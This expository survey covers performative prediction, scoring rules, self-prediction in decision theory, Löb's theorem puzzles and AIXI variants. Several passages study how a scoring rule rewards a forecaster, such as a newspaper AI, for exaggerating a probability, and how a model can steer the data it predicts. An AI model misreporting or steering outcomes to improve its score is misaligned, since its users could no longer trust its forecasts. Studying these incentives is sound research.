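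Part of the disagreement is about what kind of machine the predictor is. A predictor that lists the fixed points and selects among them needs some standard for choosing, and the search can take a very large amount of computation, whereas a predictor that only corrects its last forecast needs no standard. In the example of the three depositors, the second kind's forecast ends at 0 if it starts below 1/2 and at 1 if it starts above, so whether the bank survives depends on an accident of the predictor's early training.

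Maxwell's *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes two ways this kind of correction could happen unplanned. In the first, puzzled operators keep asking the same question, and each time the machine accounts for how people will respond to its previous answer, until the answer stops changing. The second happens within a single forecast. The machine simulates itself, each copy simulates another, and the last copy runs out of computing power and crashes. The copy above it forecasts what happens after a crash, the next copy forecasts what happens after that forecast, and so on up to the real machine. Each layer applies f once. If a copy near the bottom answers 0.4 about the depositors' bank, the copy six layers further up will answer 0.002.

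Maxwell says every layer comes one step closer to a fixed point. That is true of the depositors, but with a sharply contrary person, each layer would reverse the answer below it, and the final forecast would depend on whether the number of layers was odd or even.

### Why a good score can reward a false report

Machine predictors usually learn from a score. A *scoring rule* grades a forecaster on the probability p it announced and on what then happened. The rule is *strictly proper* if a forecaster that can't influence the event expects its best score only when it announces the probability it believes. The quadratic rule, which gives a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, is strictly proper. So is the log loss, which measured the lamp machine's forecasts in bits.

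Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examined what happens when the forecast does influence the event. They treat fixed points as the honest reports, since these are the only ones the forecaster still believes after making them. The difficulty is easy to see with the quadratic rule. If the forecaster announces p and the event then has probability q = f(p), the expected penalty is

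q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero at a fixed point. The term q(1 − q) is the penalty for the event being uncertain, and it is highest when q is 1/2. A forecaster without influence over the event can reduce only the first penalty, while one with influence can also reduce the second by making the event more predictable. Close to a fixed point, a small exaggeration adds very little to the misreporting penalty, which grows with the square of the gap between p and q, but it reduces the uncertainty penalty in proportion to its size. Exaggerating therefore lowers the total penalty unless f is flat at the fixed point or q is exactly 1/2.

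For example, let f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The only honest forecast is 0.6, with an expected penalty of 0.24. If the forecaster announces 1, the event has probability 0.8 and the expected penalty falls to 0.20. This is the lowest possible expected penalty, even though the forecaster has called an event certain when it has a one-in-five chance of not happening. A forecaster who instead kept replacing each forecast with the probability it produced would quickly approach the honest forecast, because each correction halves the distance to 0.6.

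Choosing a different proper rule doesn't remove the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule there is some map with a single attracting fixed point for which another report scores better than the fixed point. They also show that if f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the best report is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. The problem doesn't arise with the three depositors because the curve is flat at 0 and 1, where the best reports are honest.

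Their own bank is more typical. A newspaper's AI announces the probability of a run, and the probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The honest forecasts are 10, 60 and 90 percent. Under the quadratic rule, the AI scores best by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the actual probability of a run 94.6 percent. The honest forecast of 10 percent would probably have saved the bank, but the score includes no credit for saving it.

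The possible error is smaller when the forecaster has less influence. If the slope of f never exceeds L in size, the announced and actual probabilities in a yes-or-no forecast differ by at most L/2 under the quadratic rule. The general bound on this gap is L × M / γ, where M is an upper limit on how steeply an honest forecaster's expected score can change with its beliefs, and γ is the least curvature of that expected score. When L is below 1, the distance from the fixed point is at most this bound divided by 1 − L. In simulations of yes-or-no forecasts with straight-line maps, the largest errors equalled the quadratic bound for slopes up to 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues also generated 1,000 random linear maps with five outcomes and solved 948 of them. The best report was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the actual probabilities, and the bound was usually much larger than the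 error.

With two outcomes, some proper rules can make the error arbitrarily small for a given limit on influence, but their stakes vary wildly. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents for accuracy near 1/2. They prove that any rule with a small enough error must have stakes that vary in this way. They also prove that no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three outcomes.

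Training can avoid the problem by not rewarding the predictor for its influence on the outcome. If training holds q fixed while adjusting p, only the misreporting term can change, so the predictor has no incentive to exaggerate. If repeated adjustments converge, they reach a fixed point that depends on the starting point.

### When retraining settles down

Companies regularly retrain their models on new data, often without asking whether the old model caused the data to change. For instance, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a branch of machine learning theory, in which the distribution of data depends on the model in use. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the first model produces,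 so that retraining on that data would return the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss when each is scored on the data it would itself produce.

One of their examples is a biased coin that responds to the forecast. With suitable numbers, the model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the actual probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ. A model trained before anyone reacts has θ = 0.2, so it predicts a 70 percent chance of heads, and the actual chance becomes 74 percent. Retraining moves θ to 0.24, then 0.248, and eventually to 0.25, where the forecast and the actual chance are both 75 percent. The optimal model has θ = 1/3. It predicts an 83 percent chance of heads when the actual chance is 77 percent, for the same reason that the newspaper exaggerates.

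Whether retraining settles depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε says how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the parameters. The curvature γ says how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values, and the smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if

εβ/γ < 1

then there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. If the ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to about a thousandth. At 0.99 the guarantee needs 69 rounds to halve it. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), which studies how to give reliable prediction intervals once retraining has settled, notes the same slowdown as the ratio approaches 1.

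Retraining can fail if any of these conditions is dropped. In the "below one half" map, which Perdomo and colleagues use as a warning, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so a forecaster that retrains on the latest outcome alternates between 1 and 0 for ever. Jumps like this occur in practice. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite evidence from public schools in Wisconsin, where pupils receive extra help if their predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff and is higher for pupils just below it, who get the help, than for those just above.

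A stable model is much easier to recognise than an optimal one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the data a model helps to create are enough to check whether it is stable, but checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how the world would react to every other model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model helps to create give no reason to change it, even if another model would do much better. But Perdomo and colleagues found that if the loss has enough curvature and doesn't change too steeply with the data, every stable model lies within a distance proportional to ε of every optimal one.

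Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also distinguish two ways a new model can lower its loss. It can *learn*, by fitting the present data better, or *steer*, by making the data easier to predict. Ordinary retraining optimises only for learning, although deploying the result may still change people's behaviour. A search for the optimal model rewards both learning and steering, so optimality is a questionable goal for a video platform that could make its users easier to predict by narrowing their tastes.

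Most later work tries to weaken the conditions for stability. The original theorem requires a curvature in the parameters that a neural network's loss generally lacks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) instead lets the data depend on the network's predictions, so that two sets of parameters with identical predictions have identical effects. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, retrain on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest, and prove that this reaches a stable model in a broader class of problems. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), retraining can converge even under strong feedback if the data also contain a small signal that doesn't react to the model and each round suitably normalises or regularises the result.

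Such improvements have a limit. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable model is in general as hard as a class of problems called PPAD, which includes finding Nash equilibria in games and has no known efficient method. Farina and Perdomo avoid this obstacle by accepting a random mixture of models instead of a single one. They use *no-regret* algorithms, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. If a predictor picks at random among all the models such an algorithm has produced, the mixture becomes stable as the number of rounds grows, however the world reacts, even if its reactions change abruptly.

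Their method works on the contrary person too. If the forecaster starts from 0 and then announces the average of all past outcomes instead of the latest one, its forecasts are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and so on, approaching 1/2, while the person presses the button half the time. No constant forecast would have done noticeably better on those outcomes. The success is modest, because the forecaster still can't predict the next press any better than a coin toss.

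Maxwell's remedy is to ask the predictor what would happen if everyone ignored its answer. This makes f constant and eliminates the self-fulfilling and self-defeating answers. The answer may no longer be true once people act on it, so the operators must also ask about each response they are considering. A machine that uses its forecasts to decide what to do can't as easily use this method to predict its own next action, because if it ignored the forecast it would have to decide in some other way.

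## Whether a deliberating agent can predict its own choice

A machine that acts on its forecasts could avoid the trouble with forecasting its next action by not forecasting it at all. Its model would give probabilities to states of the world and to what would follow each action, but none to the actions themselves. Of the two factors in a forecast of the next turn, it would keep the environment model, P(o | h, a), and drop the agent model, P(a | h). This is the simplest way to divide a model between self and world, and choosing doesn't seem to need anything more. If U(o) is the value of observing o, the expected value of action a is

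the sum over all o of P(o | h, a) × U(o)

and the probability of taking a doesn't appear in it.

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that rational agents should divide their models like this. Levi's slogan was "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?*, separates two versions of the idea. In the weak version, someone choosing between options isn't certain of taking, or of not taking, any one of them. In the strong version, which Spohn and Levi defended, the chooser assigns no probabilities at all to the options. Levi applied this only to the choice at hand, so a planner could still predict its own later choices.

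### Betting on one's own choice

Many theorists measure a person's probabilities by the bets they would accept. If Ann will pay up to 45 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, her probability of rain is 0.45, the ratio of price to prize. Spohn argued in 1977 that this ratio does not measure a probability when the bet is on the person's own action. Suppose Ann would rather stay in than go out, but would go out for a gain of more than 4 dollars. If a bet on her going out costs 10 dollars and pays 15, she should buy it and go out, because she gains 5. If it costs 4 dollars and pays 6, she should refuse, because she would gain only 2. The ratio is two-thirds in both cases. Her willingness to bet depends on the size of the gain, so she has no betting rate for going out and, if probabilities are betting rates, no probability of going out either.

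Rabinowicz, who supplied this reconstruction, objects that Ann should buy the first bet only if she is sure she will then go out. She might be sure because she trusts her own rationality. But then she is predicting her choice with certainty, which even the weak version forbids.

Levi's argument starts from the weak version and tries to reach the strong one. Say that staying in is worth 20 to Ann and going out is worth 10. Someone offers her a bet that costs p and pays 10 if she stays in. She now has four options:

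| | Buy the bet | Refuse the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in | 30 − p | 20 |
| Go out | 10 − p | 10 |

At any price up to 10, Ann can do no better than to buy the bet and stay in. She will pay as much as 10 for a bet that pays 10 if she stays in, so her betting rate for staying in is 1. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain to stay in. But Levi held that an option is available only to someone who thinks they might take it, so going out was never available to Ann. The same would be true of every option that a rational agent rejects. Rules of rational choice would then exclude nothing, because only the best options would be available. Levi avoided this result by not assigning probabilities to options.

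Rabinowicz accepts that Ann would buy the bet as part of a package with staying in, but denies that this reveals what she would pay for the bet alone. Similarly, a motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if there is any doubt about changing lanes. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replied that Ann is choosing the package itself. If she can choose it, then once she has chosen it she has no reason to doubt that she will stay in. If she can't, she isn't deliberating about whether to stay in.

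I think this answers the example but not Rabinowicz's main point. Offering Ann the bet gives her a new reason to stay in, so her response can't show how likely she was to stay in before the offer, but that doesn't prove she had no such probability. Rabinowicz describes a bet that would leave her motives alone. Ann agrees on a price for a ticket that pays 100 if she stays in, with no idea whether she will have to buy or sell it. If her probability of staying in is 0.7 and she guards against the worse case, she will accept only a price of 70, because at any other price either buying or selling would lose money on average. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is rare, but the example shows that a probability for one's own choice can have some connection with betting.

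Levi's reply also narrowed the claim. The argument depends on equating probabilities with betting rates, and an agent that gives its options probabilities anyway isn't incoherent. Levi objected that those probabilities are a "useless epiphenomenon". Spohn had made the same objection in 1977, arguing that people choose the action they like best, however probable it is.

But such a probability can save effort. Rabinowicz points out that an agent might spend less time on an option that looks unattractive and is unlikely to be its choice. The chess program AlphaZero works rather like this. Its neural network estimates which moves its search will favour, and the search spends most of its time on those moves. Rabinowicz adds that changing self-predictions can explain why some decisions won't settle. In the Death in Damascus puzzle, a man knows that Death will be waiting in whichever city Death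 has predicted he will go to. As he leans towards Aleppo, he thinks it more likely that Death is there, which makes Damascus look better, and the reverse happens as he leans towards Damascus.

### Gaps that spread

A probability missing from one place in a model also has to be missing from others. Suppose E is an event that depends on whether the agent does A. The rules of probability give

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)]

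The philosopher Alan Hájek gives the example of a man deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq. Suppose the probability that his wife will worry is 0.9 if he goes to Iraq, 0.1 if he goes to Italy, and 0.3 overall. Then the probability that he goes to Iraq must be 0.25. So if he doesn't assign a probability to going to Iraq, he can't assign one to her worrying either. Similarly, while the lamp machine is deciding whether to switch on its lamp, it can't assign a probability to the lamp being lit. It can predict what each action would do, but not what it will see.

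In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) considers gaps like these a serious problem because they conflict with the usual definition of conditional probability and with the rule that beliefs change only in response to evidence. A person could have a well-supported probability for tomorrow's choice, lose it when they start deliberating, and regain one when they finish. Someone might also use excellent evidence to predict what they think is a stranger's choice, discover that the choice is their own, and have to give up the prediction. Vavova writes in *Deliberation and prediction* that Hájek finds only bad arguments for the thesis.

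Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that gaps are common in anything that takes time to update. Before lunch, Miss Marple is 75 percent confident that the butler did it. At lunch she learns something important, and she spends the afternoon working out what it means. During that time, her old probability no longer represents her view, and she doesn't have a new one yet. This makes the gap less alarming, but it would also make the thesis a result of slow thinking, which a faster thinker could escape.

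Liu and Price's deeper reason is what philosophers call *transparency*. When someone asks me whether I believe it is raining, I look out of the window rather than examine my mind. Likewise, a hotel guest asked whether they will have toast today considers whether to have it. The guest could answer the same question about tomorrow by looking at what they usually order, but answering today's question that way would leave the decision unmade. Liu and Price therefore defend a narrower thesis, that agents can't take responsibility for a choice and at the same time treat it as something to discover from evidence about themselves. They allow that a phone in the guest's pocket could calculate the probability of toast while the guest deliberates. Whether the phone is part of the agent depends on what one means by "agent".

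That concession matters more for machines than for people, since an engineer can easily add a module that predicts what the rest of the machine will choose. The important question is how the machine uses the prediction. The decision theorist Jim Joyce argued against Levi in 2002 that agents need probabilities for their own acts, partly because they couldn't otherwise represent those acts as the results of their decisions. But Liu and Price (2019) point out in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that Joyce also thought it always fallacious to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should", and that he let deliberating agents ignore evidence about what they were likely to do. They conclude that Joyce and Levi disagreed mostly about whether to call an intention a belief. Both would let a machine store a probability for its next action, provided the probability didn't affect how good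 the action seemed.

### Deciding what one already expects to decide

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, a paper for the Aristotelian Society, argues that predicting your decision with certainty need not interfere with making it. Suppose you pay neuroscientists to ensure that you decide to go for a walk at 7:30 each morning. One cold morning at seven, you decide to stay on the couch, though you remain confident that the scientists will change your mind. At 7:30 you think, fine, I'll go. You didn't have to forget the prediction, and it didn't settle the decision, because you used evidence to predict whether you would walk and reasons for walking to decide whether to walk.

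Hieronymi distinguishes being certain of an outcome from the outcome being impervious to one's decision, and this distinction counts against Levi's weak thesis. If a genetic condition has a 30 percent chance of becoming fatal whatever the patient does, the outcome is uncertain, but there is no point in deliberating about it. A person may also be certain that they will marry their partner, though the marriage depends entirely on their decision. Self-predictions can also be good reasons for a decision. Someone who knows that they will hold firm has more reason to become a whistle-blower, and a habitual procrastinator has reason to decline a book review they would never write. On Hieronymi's account, self-prediction becomes a problem when people predict that they will decide something other than what they now think best.

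Spohn eventually put the decision itself into the model. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) describes a "reflexive" model, in which the agent's decision process, with its beliefs and desires, causes the action. The decision can also have other effects, as in a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A scientist offers 10,000 dollars to anyone who, by midnight, intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness. A brain scan checks the intention, and the payment doesn't depend on drinking. In an ordinary model, drinking causes only sickness, so an agent that expects to choose rationally at noon can't sincerely intend to drink. In Spohn's model, a firm decision before midnight causes both the favourable scan and the drinking. The money outweighs the sickness, so the agent decides to drink and doesn't reconsider at noon.

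Spohn applied the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem, in which an open box holds 1,000 dollars and a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected the agent to take the closed box alone. After decades of defending taking both boxes, Spohn concluded that the agent should take only the closed box if its decision caused the prediction. Spohn acknowledges a weakness in this account, which is that an agent who first hears of the boxes when standing in front of them must already have been committed to a choice it had never considered.

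Despite this change, Spohn kept the ban on probabilities for actions at the point where the agent compares its options. The reflexive model contains what the agent knows for certain about its own decision process, and everything that follows from it. To find the best action, Spohn removes that process from the model, along with the probabilities it gave to the actions. If the decision also caused something else, such as the result of the scan, the smaller model keeps a link between the action and that effect. The agent can therefore have a full model of itself, but it doesn't use its prediction of the present choice to make that choice.

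### Five dollars or ten

The *five-and-ten problem* shows what can happen without such a restriction. An agent can take a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill, and it wants as much money as possible. Suppose it examines its own program and becomes certain that it will take the five. To evaluate the ten, it needs the probability of each outcome given that it takes the ten. The usual definition is

P(outcome | ten) = P(outcome and ten) / P(ten)

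which is now 0/0. Rabinowicz mentions that a theory can allow conditional probabilities even where this ratio is undefined. But then the ratio places no constraint on them. The agent could expect nothing at all from the ten without breaking this rule, take the five, and never see any evidence that it was wrong.

Certainty about the choice isn't needed at the start. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that begins with no opinion and reasons its way into the same mistake. It has a formal system of logic, its own source code and the code of its surroundings, and it follows this program:

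1. Search all proofs up to a certain length for one that shows "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y", where x is greater than y.
2. If the search finds one, take the five.
3. Otherwise, take the ten.

This can go wrong even though the five is worth 5 and the ten is worth 10. In formal logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so for an agent that takes the five, the statement "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing" is true.

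Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". Suppose P has a proof short enough for the search to find. Then the agent takes the five and gets 5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the ten, so the second half is true as well. The agent's logic can reproduce this argument, so it proves that if P is provable, P is true.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, does the rest. It applies to any formal system that can express enough arithmetic to reason about its own proofs. If such a system proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. The proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P":

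1. Suppose S is provable. Then the system can also prove that S is provable, and from these two results it can prove P.
2. The system has already shown that if P is provable, P is true. So if S is provable, P is true.
3. That conclusion is S itself, so the system has now proved S.
4. Since S is provable, P follows.

If the agent searches for long enough, it finds a proof of P and takes the five. Each step of its reasoning is valid, and everything it has proved is true. The proof is a fixed point because the agent makes it accurate by acting on it. The agent expects to do what it thinks best, so by Hieronymi's standard this should be a happy case. But the people in Hieronymi's examples have reasons for their choices that don't come from the prediction, while this agent's only reason to avoid the ten is a statement that is true because the agent avoids the ten.

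### An action that only a fault would cause

Giving every action a small positive probability isn't enough to solve the problem. Cosmic rays occasionally corrupt a computer's memory. Suppose a robot expects to take the five and would take the ten only about once in a million times. In 99 percent of those rare cases, a cosmic ray has damaged its memory, which costs 1,000 dollars to repair. Given that the robot takes the ten, its expected gain is

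10 − 0.99 × 1,000 = −980 dollars

The robot takes the five, and its estimate remains accurate. All its probabilities are well defined, but it has confused a cause of the action with a consequence. Deciding to take the ten wouldn't cause a cosmic ray to strike. If the model treated the action as an intervention, a value set from outside, the ray would no longer affect the calculation.

This *cosmic-ray problem* also shows why it isn't enough to keep the probability of an action out of its own expected value. The robot never reasons that it should take the five because it probably will. It considers only what accompanies each action, but what accompanies an action depends on the robot's own habits. It almost never takes the ten deliberately, so nearly all its information about taking the ten comes from malfunctions.

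### Forcing the agent to explore

One repair is to make the agent act at random now and then. Suppose the robot chooses between the bills by coin toss once in every 1,000 decisions. In a million decisions, it then takes the ten about 500 times at random and about once because of a fault. Its memory is damaged in only about 0.2 percent of the cases where it takes the ten, so the expected gain is about 8 dollars. That is more than 5, so the robot starts to take the ten deliberately. Faults then make up a tiny share of the cases, and the estimate rises to almost 10 dollars. But the random choices have to be common enough to outweigh the faults. If the robot tosses a coin only once in 10,000 decisions, it expects to lose about 9 dollars by taking the ten, and it keeps taking the five.

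Exploration also blocks the proof in the five-and-ten problem, provided the agent can't predict its random choices. If the agent might take the ten and get 10 dollars, a reliable logic can't prove that taking the ten yields nothing. But an agent that can predict the next output of its own random number generator may know that it won't explore this time, in which case the problem returns.

How much the agent loses by acting at random depends on the actions. A random choice between two bills loses very little, but a random step near a cliff might be fatal. Long plans are also hard to explore. If each step has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a particular unusual action, the agent will try a given sequence of 20 such actions about once in 10^66 attempts.

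Random actions can also have different results from deliberate ones. In a puzzle called Troll Bridge, a troll destroys a bridge whenever an agent crosses it for a bad reason, and one version counts random exploration as a bad reason. An agent that has only crossed at random will have seen the bridge destroyed every time, and will have no experience of crossing deliberately, which would be safe. Evidence from random exploration is therefore useful only if the results don't depend on why the agent acted.

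### Doing whatever one proves one won't do

Another repair, for agents that reason by proof, is to "play chicken with the universe". Before comparing its options, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take a particular action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. The agent acts like the contrary person with two buttons, but it only contradicts proofs about itself.

If the agent could prove that taking the ten yields nothing, it could prove in a few more lines that it won't take the ten, because it can easily prove from the code of its surroundings that taking the ten yields 10 dollars, and it can't get both amounts. If the first search is long enough to include those lines, the agent would find this proof and take the ten, so its logic would have proved something false. A logic that proves only truths therefore can't contain a misleading proof short enough for the agent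 to find. The second search finds no reason to prefer the five, and the agent takes the ten.

With a reliable logic, the chicken rule is never triggered, so the agent never has to act at random. But the rule only prevents the agent from proving what it will choose. It doesn't help the robot in the cosmic-ray problem, which was almost certain of its choice without a proof.

The chicken rule fails in another version of Troll Bridge, even for an agent that uses only proofs. This troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses and the agent's logic is inconsistent, meaning that it can prove a contradiction. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing is safe, or if the chicken rule makes it cross. Suppose it can prove that crossing destroys the bridge. If it crosses anyway, it must also have proved either that crossing is safe or that it wouldn't cross. Either proof, together with the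 fact that it crossed, yields a contradiction, so its logic is inconsistent and the troll destroys the bridge. The agent has therefore proved that if it can prove that crossing destroys the bridge, then crossing does destroy it. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that crossing destroys the bridge, so it doesn't cross. If its logic is consistent, crossing would have been safe. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so the agent can't rule out the inconsistency that would make the troll destroy the bridge.

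## Universal predictors that include themselves

Agents that choose by proof run into problems because they try to settle statements about their own actions with certainty. An agent could instead assign probabilities to its own actions, as it does to everything else, and correct them from experience. Theorists study this option through idealised agents with unlimited memory and computing time, which leaves only the difficulties of self-reference. Most of these agents are variations on AIXI.

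### AIXI and the worlds it leaves out

AIXI's world-model is a weighted sum of environment models. Call an observation together with its reward a *percept*. Each environment model ν gives the probability of any series of percepts, given the agent's actions, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. The sum is

ξ(percepts | actions) = the sum over all ν of 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(percepts | actions)

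An environment with a 10-bit program therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight of one with a 20-bit program. AIXI then searches exhaustively for the actions with the highest expected reward under ξ.

The sum makes ξ a very good predictor. If μ is the true environment, one of the terms is 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(percepts | actions), so ξ can't give the percepts a lower probability than that. ξ's total loss in bits therefore exceeds that of a predictor that used μ from the beginning by at most K(μ). If the true environment has a 500-bit program, AIXI loses at most 500 extra bits over its whole life, so its predictions must eventually become nearly as good as those of a predictor that uses μ. This bound only requires the true environment to be one of the terms in the sum, a condition that game theorists call a *grain of truth*. It holds even if the environment isn't stable or repetitive.

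AIXI's hypotheses don't include an environment that contains another AIXI. Its mixture over environments, ξ, covers only those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, by producing estimates that rise towards the right value. ξ itself can be approximated this way. But AIXI also has to find the best action, and rising estimates can't settle which one that is, because the estimate for an action that currently looks worse may still rise above the others. AIXI's behaviour is therefore harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. If two AIXIs interact, each faces an environment to which it gave no weight, and neither is guaranteed to learn to predict the other.

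Meulemans and colleagues explain why adding the missing hypotheses by hand doesn't help. Suppose Alice and Bob are learners playing a game, and someone adds Bob's policy to Alice's hypotheses. Alice now predicts differently and so plays differently, and Bob may have no hypothesis that fits her new policy. Giving him one changes his policy, which Alice's hypotheses may no longer include, and so on. Alice and Bob need a set of hypotheses that already contains the agents who learn from it.

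### The anvil problem

AIXI's actions are only inputs to its environment models, so nothing that happens in a modelled environment can alter the calculation that chooses those actions. Suppose AIXI runs on a computer inside a robot that stands under a hanging anvil and holds the rope. It may have learned from watching other robots that anvils flatten whatever they land on, but it can't represent the computer inside its own robot as the source of its future commands. Some of its hypotheses may predict that the rewards stop when the rope slips, but only as a brute fact about the environment, and AIXI has no special reason to favour them. Theorists call this the *anvil problem*. AIXI can't solve it by trial and error, because dropping the anvil to get the evidence would destroy the computer it runs on.

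Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, describes a milder case that the robot survives. It cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory, so that it sometimes does something it didn't choose to do. Say a visit to one of these rooms is worth 10 if all goes well, but on one visit in five the robot smashes some equipment, which costs 100. The average visit is then worth

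0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12

AIXI can learn that smashing equipment reduces its reward by 100. But it plans its actions instead of predicting them. Since it plans not to smash anything, it values the next visit at 10 and goes back in.

Not every danger to the hardware has this effect. Nate Soares objected to AIXI with a game in which a box of prizes destroys itself if it detects heat from an agent that is thinking too hard. Wyeth replies that a practical approximation of AIXI that controls its own computations could learn about the heat as it learns about any other effect of its actions. AIXI's limitation is narrower than Soares's example suggests. It can't learn that the action it takes may differ from the one it chose.

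One repair, which Wyeth calls "hardened AIXI", recalculates at every step which actions the agent really chose, so that it can attribute any departure from them to the environment. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went much further by modelling the agent as a set of bits in the memory of the program that runs the universe. That program can overwrite the agent's bits like any others. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, accept that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

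### Self-AIXI

In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues gave AIXI a self-model. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps the mixture over environments and adds a mixture ζ over policies it might be following:

ζ(a | h) = the sum over all π of ω(π | h) × π(a | h)

Here ω(π | h) is the weight of policy π after history h, and it rises whenever π predicted the agent's latest action better than the other policies did. Self-AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will afterwards behave as ζ predicts. It therefore maximises only over the present action and predicts its later actions instead of searching over them.

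An agent that looks only one step ahead can gain the effect of longer planning, because each of its choices improves slightly on what ζ predicted, and ζ learns from those choices. Once ζ predicts an agent that plans one step ahead, adding another step of planning gives the effect of two. Once ζ has learned to predict that behaviour, the effect is three, and so on. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's, given two assumptions.

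One condition is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies in ζ. This is the grain-of-truth condition again, and Catt and colleagues gave no example that met it. The other condition limits how badly the self-model can go wrong after an unusual action. Let the *shortfall* be the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward the agent expects from behaving as ζ predicts. The expected shortfall after the worst action must be at most 1 + α times the shortfall after the actions the agent usually takes, where α is less than 1/γ − 1 and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later reward. If γ is 0.9, the shortfall after the worst action can be at most about 11 percent larger than after the usual ones. Once the self-model is accurate, the shortfall at each step is therefore at most γ(1 + α) times the shortfall one step later. Since that factor is below 1 and rewards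 are bounded, applying this limit over more and more future steps shows that the present shortfall must approach zero.

Wyeth objects that this assumption is "inscrutable and essentially assumes the conclusion", and gives an example, suggested by a researcher called Diffractor, where the assumption fails. An agent on an island could jump into the sea and swim to a better island. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 5, reaching the other island 10 and drowning 0, and the agent's self-model gives a 40 percent chance that it will swim after jumping. Jumping then has an expected value of 4, so the agent stays and never finds out that it would have swum. AIXI would plan both the jump and the swim, so it would jump.

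Catt and colleagues conjectured that the assumption holds for all reasonable sets of hypotheses, except perhaps some exotic ones. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this for the simplicity-weighted mixtures that matter most here. For any fixed number of planned steps, some combination of environment and programming language for measuring simplicity prevents the agent from ever learning to act optimally by its own standards, even though it has a grain of truth. Letting the number of planned steps grow without limit can restore convergence, but it brings back much of the search that self-prediction was supposed to avoid.

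### Joint AIXI

Self-AIXI is still a decoupled agent, because its two mixtures never exchange information. Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter analyse, has a single universal mixture ξ_U over whole histories, in which actions and percepts alternate. It predicts the next percept e from

ξ_U(e | h, a) = ξ_U(h, a, e) / ξ_U(h, a)

and plans ahead with these predictions. When it takes an action, the hypotheses that made that action likely gain weight, so what it does can change what it expects of the world.

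Joint AIXI is the most direct way to put the agent inside its own model, but it loses AIXI's guarantee. Its actions are harder to compute than anything in its mixture, so the mixture has no grain of truth for the history that includes them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

ξ_U can fail to learn even a trivial environment, such as a lamp that lights exactly when the machine's motor switches it on. For some infinite sequences of on and off, the probability that ξ_U assigns to the lamp's correct state does not converge to 1. AIXI's mixture avoids this problem because "the lamp copies the motor" is a short program that treats the motor's movements only as inputs.

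The cause is that some programs in the mixture stop after printing part of a history, so the probabilities of "on" and "off" can add up to less than 1. If they are 0.6 and 0.01, the remaining 0.39 is the probability that the history ends there. *Normalising* divides each by their sum, which raises the probability of "on" to about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this correction the predictor eventually learns every deterministic environment that AIXI considers, whatever the actions. So in the lamp example, the uncorrected predictor's persistent error is to assign probability to the history ending, not to the wrong state of the lamp.

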